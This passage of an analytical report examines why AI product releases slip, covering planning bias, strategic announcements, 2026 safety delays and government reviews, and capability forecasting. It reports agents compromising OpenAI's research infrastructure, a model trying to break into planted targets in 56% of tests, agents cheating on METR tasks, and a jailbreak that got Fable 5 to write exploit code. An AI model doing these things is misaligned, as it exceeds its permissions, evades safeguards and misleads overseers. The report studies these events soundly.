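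In other experiments, the researchers asked people to think aloud while making predictions. Most described how the work would go and hardly mentioned earlier projects. When they did consider past delays, they tended to blame unusual events that wouldn't happen again. Predictions became more realistic when the researchers made people connect their past experience with the task in front of them. People who predicted how long someone else would take were also less optimistic.

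This fits how companies explain their delays. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model first because of an unexpected research result and then to run extra safety tests. Both reasons may be true, and nobody could have predicted either one in March, but it was predictable that something would cause a delay.

A release also has to wait for its slowest part. Suppose five teams work on a product's model, tools, security, servers and testing, and each has an 85% chance of finishing by a certain date. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five finish on time is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. A manager who asks each team will hear that it will probably finish on time, and may then announce a date that the company is more likely to miss than meet.

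Unlike students writing theses, companies have professional planners and records of earlier projects, but some of their leaders still seem to make the same mistake. Elon Musk said in 2025 that his company xAI would release Grok 5 by the end of that year, and in November he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. When METR listed recent models in May 2026, xAI's entry was Grok 4.3, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that xAI missed the second date too.

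### Why a company might announce early on purpose

Developers can also profit from announcing optimistic release dates. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), the economists Farrell and Saloner modelled a market in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, such as a computer system that attracts more software as it gains users. Customers arrive over time, and an old product is available before a new one. If customers don't know the new product is coming, they keep buying the old one, which may gain so many users that the new product can't displace it.

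An announcement changes this because some customers now wait, so the old product gains fewer users and the new one starts with buyers ready to adopt it. This can be enough for the new product to win a market it would otherwise have lost. Farrell and Saloner showed that the result can leave people worse off overall, because those who already own the old product are left with a product that fewer and fewer others use. Even a completely honest announcement can have this effect.

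How well this fits AI depends on the product. Companies that buy models by the token can switch easily, so the promise of a model next spring gives them little reason to turn down a better one today. Voice assistants are closer to the 1986 model, because people keep a phone or a set of speakers for years and outside developers want to support whichever assistant has the most users. Apple and Amazon both lagged behind ChatGPT and had a great deal to gain by persuading customers to stay.

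In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao studied "vaporware", products that a company promises but releases very late or never. In their model, a firm dishonestly announces a product early to discourage rivals from developing a similar one. They compared the model with data on software announcements and concluded that some firms did this deliberately.

Frontier developers are unlikely to scare each other out of the market by announcing early dates, because they are all building agents already and can see how quickly rivals catch up. An early date seems more useful for keeping customers, investors and staff. But customers may stop buying the current product while they wait for the next one, and they may stop believing the company. Some Apple customers sued over the Siri adverts.

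It is hard to tell from a missed date whether a company made an honest mistake or deliberately exaggerated, but internal targets help. A company that exaggerates should miss its public date but roughly meet a later private one, while a company that is fooling itself should miss both. Limp's public date for the first Alexa preview was the end of 2023, slightly earlier than the internal target of early 2024. But Amazon missed the internal target by about a year, which an intention to mislead customers wouldn't explain.

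## How do safety findings and government reviews move a release?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed models because the models were too good at breaking into computers. Most of these delays lasted two to six weeks, and only one came from a binding government order. Apple and Amazon, by contrast, delayed products because the products didn't work well enough, and Apple missed its Siri deadline by 461 days.

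### From a trained model to general release

A frontier model in the United States now goes through roughly six steps before anyone can use it. These steps often overlap, and a developer may keep training the model during several of them.

| Step | What happens | What obliges the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and internal agents start working with the model | Company policy |
| Capability tests | The company checks for dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Company policy |
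| Added safeguards | The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds monitoring | Company policy |
| Government access | Federal experts test the model for up to 30 days | Nothing: an executive order makes this voluntary |
| Limited release | Selected organisations get the model first | The company's choice, sometimes at the government's request |
| General release | Any paying customer can use the model | No federal licence needed |

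The government can still stop a release under other laws, as Anthropic found in June.

The second step depends on risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has committed to add protections. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical", and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. One is to find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks that exploit those flaws, all without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target after receiving only a broad goal.

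OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell below this line, and the company's next model, Astra, crossed it. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't build a complete one by itself. OpenAI rated it "High", one level down. Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

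Even with examples this clear, applying a threshold requires judgement, because somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many". OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. It can also rewrite the rules, and announced in August that it would revise the framework. A revision could make the rules stricter, but companies can also loosen their rules, as Anthropic did when it removed its unconditional promise to pause.

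### Mythos and Fable, April to July

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected users. On 9 June it released two products built on a newer model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, and put Claude Fable 5 on general release with much stronger safeguards.

The main addition was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately made them block many harmless requests too. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

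A developer can respond to a worrying test result by making the product refuse more requests. This may save weeks, but it also makes the model less useful to customers, which release dates don't reflect. Many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. News reports often attribute the order to the White House instead.

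The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

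If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But this is Anthropic's account of a dispute over its own product, and the letter didn't include the government's specific reasons. Officials may have worried more about what the next jailbreak might allow than about this one.

Anthropic and the government then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a first group of users, which Fortune (2026) describes as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

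Pre-release testing hadn't prevented this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, and one was found almost immediately. The government and the company hadn't agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model.

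Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale like this might have prevented the shutdown, and it would probably do more than longer testing to make releases predictable.

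### GPT-5.6, June and July

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

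OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners were due to get access, and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving it "customer by customer". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

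The review delayed the wide release by at most 13 days, assuming that OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone on 26 June. The delay it caused may have been shorter, because OpenAI might have held some customers back anyway. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also gives the company's uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities as a reason for a phased release. In his memo to staff, reported on 25 June, Altman hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later", and it came 14 days after that report.

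It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have refused. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given the company a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But a source had told Axios in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The request also came within two weeks of the order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market. OpenAI therefore had good reason to agree, even though the request was voluntary.

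### Astra, July to September

Astra's delays began before OpenAI knew how dangerous the model was.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the service that runs code for models in training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure |
| Late July to early August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
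| 7 August | Announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient, and promised to release it "soon" |
| 3 September | Began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra |

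The July shutdown followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, while the August slowdown followed tests of Astra itself. OpenAI acted on preliminary results and confirmed the rating more than three weeks later, so it risked an unnecessary delay. A threshold has to require developers to take that risk if it is to work before a dangerous model gets loose.

OpenAI used the time to add protections. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave both models the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting targets placed nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

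OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got Astra first so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI planned to add paid plans and access for programmers over the following days, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

Astra's delay can't be measured, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date. When the company revealed the slowdown, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the release timing as unclear. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration of "plans to delay the release", so the company presumably had a date in mind.

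The restrictions can't have delayed Astra by more than 45 days, because it wasn't out on 20 July, when the first restrictions began, and it was out on 3 September. The August finding can't account for more than 27 of those days. The true delay was probably shorter, unless OpenAI had been ready to launch on the day it shut the service down.

OpenAI held back a run for future versions of Astra longer than any other run. The hold lasted 39 days if it began with the July shutdown. Because the run was for future versions, some of the delay may fall on a later model, whose release date OpenAI hadn't announced either.

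### Where Astra's computing went

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how the August restrictions affected its GPU allocation. In the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% after the drop in July. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI gives only these percentages, but they are enough to work out the rest. If *A* is Astra's original allocation and *B* is everyone else's, then:

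```
0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A
B ≈ 2.9 × A
```

So Astra started with about a quarter of the computing in question. Setting the original total at 100 gives:

| | Before the restrictions | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Work on Astra, the restricted model, fell by more than half. Total work fell by only about 2%, because researchers who couldn't use their GPUs for Astra used them for other projects.

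The restrictions kept a possibly dangerous model out of environments that weren't secure enough for it, as OpenAI intended. They slowed that model but did very little to slow the company, because experiments on other models can produce methods that later speed up Astra's successors. A smaller model may even come out sooner because it received the spare computing power.

OpenAI's July restrictions, by contrast, shut down a service that many models relied on for training, and the company's total computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their work in safer environments. A rule meant to slow a whole developer would likewise have to limit a shared resource or total computing, because pausing whichever model looks most dangerous mostly moves the work elsewhere. The "pacing" that frontier developers' staff petitioned for in July would need this kind of rule.

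These figures cover only one week of the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, and leave out the initial training on text and the computing that serves customers. A GPU moved to another model may also be less useful there, so research could have slowed by more than 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI wanted its restriction to work. A developer that resented a rule would presumably look harder for ways around it.

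Unlike a two-week pause, some of the new safeguards take up computing power permanently. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A team with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore have about a sixth less for the work itself.

### The June executive order

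President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to those models. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

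The length of the review was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to "other trusted partners", who get the model before the public does, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A developer that followed every step could give the government 30 days and then spend further weeks on a limited release. If the limited release took 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, the public would wait 43 days.

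Agencies finished the framework at about the deadline, in early August, and briefed selected companies on it. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the briefings. Their account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), includes these details:

- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term.
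- During the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which of its employees can use it, and logs who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to the version they will release.

How finished a model is when the government tests it affects the release date. A company that shared an early version could keep working during the tests and might lose no time, but the government would be testing a different model from the one customers get. If the government asks for a nearly finished model, the results are more useful, but the launch is more likely to have to wait for them.

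Leaving out open models is a larger gap in the framework. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, abilities that the government reviews in a closed model this winter could be available to anyone by next summer in an open model that the framework doesn't cover. A review can give defenders some months to prepare, but it can't stop those abilities from becoming widely available.

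The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models it would cover. By early December, the most visible progress was on the separate White House Accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the Accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These auditors could find problems that delay a release, but they have no legal power to block one.

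### Should the government keep reviewing models?

OpenAI went along with the limited release of GPT-5.6 but objected to making the process a "long-term default". It argues that a review keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. This is a serious point about models that are good at finding security flaws, because during any delay defenders can't use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The argument is weaker when defenders get access first, as they did with Mythos and Astra. But somebody has to choose those defenders, and a small hospital or a foreign power company may not be chosen.

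The best reason for a government review is that a developer has a lot to gain from deciding its own model is safe. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both may have been right, because their models and safeguards differed. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and customers had no good way to check either company's judgement. Government testers don't lose revenue when a launch slips, and they may know about threats they can't discuss with a company.

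Some people inside the companies want the government to have more power. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic objected to the June directive but still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

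The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the current system, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for review and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, should assess the tests, and that the government should publish its criteria for trusted partners. These changes would add some time to each review, but they would also let a developer estimate in advance whether its next model will need one, which is difficult when the threshold is secret.

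### How much time testing needs

The delays of 2026 were about as long as a single round of testing.

| Model | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Government order | 14 days until the first users got it back |
| Fable 5 | Government order | 19 days offline |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request | At most 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own findings | At most 45 days |

METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and that is only one kind of test. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards before the limited release. The 14 days that some companies wanted would give the government enough time to run tests it had already prepared, but little time to investigate anything surprising.

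Thirty days is more reasonable, provided that the testers don't find much. Fixing one narrow jailbreak in Fable 5 and getting the controls lifted took 18 days, with both sides in a hurry. If testers took two weeks to find a similar problem, the whole process would take 32 days. A problem that required retraining the model would take much longer to fix. An agency could find a problem on day 25 and then have to choose between approving the model anyway and asking the company to miss its launch.

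Some problems may appear only after people have used a system for months, such as users gradually ceasing to check what an agent asks to do. A limited release helps more with these problems than a longer review would, because customers use the product while the developer can still change it easily.

A month's wait also hurts a developer less if its rivals have to wait too. At METR's latest growth rate, the leading time horizon rises by about a fifth in 30 days. If only one company submits to a review, a gap that size could decide which agent a business buys.

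## Can the arrival of more capable agents be forecast?

Forecasters can project agents' measured abilities fairly well about a year ahead, though over the past two years their usual mistake has been to underestimate them. They are worse at predicting when an ability will become a working product that people use. Confusing these two kinds of prediction can make a forecast look wrong by years, whereas safety reviews move a release by weeks.

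### Four events with separate dates

A forecast that "agents will do a bookkeeper's job in 2027" could be about any of four events:

1. A company has a model that can do the work, possibly only inside its own offices.
2. The company releases a product that uses the model.
3. The product does the work reliably enough that customers can stop redoing it.
4. Many businesses use it.

Outsiders usually learn about the first event late. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company revealed it. Even then, only selected users could try it. Nobody announces the third event, and it can come years after a release or not at all.

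### Altman's forecast for 2025

In a blog post on 6 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (NDTV, *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025); Newport, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*). Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

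| Event | Did it happen in 2025? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes, partly by late 2024 | In November 2024 OpenAI was already planning a January launch for Operator |
| Release | Yes | Operator in January, Claude Code in February, ChatGPT Agent in July |
| Reliability | Only for some programming | By November the best measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, at 50% success |
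| Adoption | Among programmers, but hardly elsewhere | Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, while ChatGPT Agent had lost most of its users |

The Information judged Altman "overly optimistic", which is fair for general office work but less fair for programming. Claude Code's revenue in early February implies that many programmers started paying for agents during 2025, although they were paying Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Altman also wrote "may", so strictly speaking no outcome could have proved him wrong.

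### The automated research intern

OpenAI's next forecast, made in an October 2025 livestream, specified months. Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information attributes the dates to Jakub Pachocki, who appeared with Altman, and says OpenAI expected to meet them, which is a stronger claim than "plausible".

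On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. But part of the definition was public by March, when Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks lasting a few days. That article also called the intern "autonomous", whereas by September it was working under human direction.

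The larger problem is that the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed at a task lasting a few days, or how much help it may have. An agent that finished one such task in ten, with a researcher correcting it twice a day, would arguably qualify. OpenAI's figures for October show that agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour assignments without help.

Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's verdict. On METR's well-defined tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, which is close to what OpenAI says its intern can do. So the first event, a capability inside the company, probably happened on time. The third event hasn't happened, and OpenAI doesn't say it has. In November the company still described people as "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

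OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by publishing a test in October 2025, with a sample of tasks, a required success rate, a limit on human help and an outside judge.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest way to forecast capability is to assume that a measured trend continues. For time horizons, the calculation has two steps:

```
doublings = log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)
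arrival date = starting date + doublings × doubling time
```

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's corrected estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Reaching tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours, would require log₂(13.9), or about 3.8, doublings. METR's corrected trend since 2023 is one doubling every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, which would put month-long tasks about 490 days after that release. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, reaching them would take almost 27 months.

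| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 104 days | March 2027 |
| 12 hours | 129 days | June 2027 |
| 12 hours | 158 days | September 2027 |
| 12 hours | 7 months | April 2028 |
| 5.3 hours | 129 days | November 2027 |
| 66 hours | 129 days | July 2026 |

The last two rows use the ends of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6. Uncertainty about where the trend stood in February moves the forecast by 16 months, more than the choice between the two growth rates does.

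The 129-day trend predicted a horizon of about 37 hours by 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, while the seven-month trend predicted about 24. METR's latest figure of roughly a working week, or 40 hours, clearly fits the faster trend. The comparison is imperfect because METR added much longer tasks in the meantime and "about a week" is a rounded number.

If the forecast is restarted from Astra, a working month is only 2.1 doublings away. Agents would reach it in April 2027 if the doubling time stays at the latest estimate of 3.6 months, in May 2027 if it is 129 days, and in November 2027 if it is seven months. Even the slowest of these forecasts is now five months earlier than it was.

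Even people who know the data well have guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the leading time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would pass about 40. The seven-month trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she guessed higher because growth seemed to have sped up. Within two months she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Her reasoning was sensible, since a few fast years can be a fluke, but a forecast between the old trend and the new one will be too low if the faster growth continues.

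A month-long horizon would be only the first of the four events, because a company would need a success rate well above 50% before it handed over a month of its own work.

### What could bend the trend

METR assumes exponential growth because, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fit much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. But the first half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so no one can tell from the data when a slowdown would begin.

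Progress could slow if whatever caused the recent acceleration runs out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress for a few years without making it permanently faster. In the spring of 2026, Todd similarly wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos's strong results might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

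Measurement errors can also make progress look faster than it is. Metavert reports that reviewers threw out at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, because the agent had cheated or otherwise not completed the task legitimately. If cheating becomes harder to spot as agents improve, some of the measured growth will be false. Fithian's finding that some tenfold increases in task length are much easier than others matters less here, since the easy range was between two and 30 minutes.

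The main reason to expect faster growth is that agents now do part of the research. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's summary of the result, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR is confident that more computing doesn't explain the speedup, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it.

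This is more direct evidence than lines of code or hours of agent time, but still quite uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central argument.

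Companies or governments could also decide to slow down. Kahn reports that in September, Pachocki hoped the industry would do so voluntarily. A trend line can't predict that decision, and most published forecasts now leave it out.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast of more capable agents is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how agents might automate programming, then AI research, and lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers that people could check later.

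The title *AI 2027* misled many readers. The authors have since added a note explaining that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when the possible delays are much longer than the possible head starts. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely single year even though a later date is more likely overall. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

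In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. It gave each measure a pace, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% to 84% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. One clear miss was the prediction of an 85% score on a coding benchmark by mid-2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

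They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. They also listed failures: the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, a merger the scenario placed in mid-2026, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had barely moved.

The overall figure combines very different rates of progress. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI research had sped up only 17% as much as they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centres had raised the overall figure. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Second Thoughts' objection was a good one, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up research.

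The group's forecasts of the key milestones have moved both earlier and later. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, with roughly the same test applied to the company's researchers.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
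| April 2025 | Takeoff in 2027 most likely, medians later | Original scenario |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons, strength of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
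| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all authors) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The April change shows how much depends on judgement. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months, from the forecast, even if agents improve no faster.

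The August update tried to avoid this problem by looking at how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain (the multiple minus one) was doubling every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching 19 in about May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, as an earlier METR study suggested it might, the same method would give May 2029.

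Kokotajlo was struck that this method, one based on revenue and one based on time horizons all gave similar dates, and he took that as a reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the update acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously picked values that suited their existing views. Three months later, they changed their forecasts by much more than that confidence would suggest.

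### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

They read METR's report to mean that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Assigning 80% of a doubling to AI gives roughly this figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. In *AI 2027*, that speed-up came five months later. Kokotajlo's August model, the group's most aggressive, had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

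The authors then tried several ways of turning this into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of their full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
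| Extend employees' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The spread is narrower than the real uncertainty, because most of these methods depend on evidence from one company and several depend on the same estimate. When METR includes other companies, its figure for the overall speed-up is 1.4. If that is correct, AI's share would be only about 1.3. The authors also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

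It is also odd that the same quantity went from 17% of the prediction to five months ahead of it within the year. Research may have sped up very sharply, but it is at least as likely that nobody can measure this well yet. METR's report is a good reason to expect these milestones sooner, but it seems like too little evidence to move a forecast by more than a year. Still, a forecaster who had ignored every such surprise since early 2025 would have a worse record than this group.

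### What the sceptics got right

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* concludes that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", roughly what others call AGI, by early 2027 probably won't come true. The post credits the company for making a prediction at all, restates it in a form that could be proved false, and works out what would have to happen along the way.

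With early 2027 only weeks away, that conclusion looks sound for publicly available models, since Hong found none that met Epoch's standard for an employee. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Sceptics have a much worse record on the first event. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would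 solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Prize problems in September 2026.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that if a leader says something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months.

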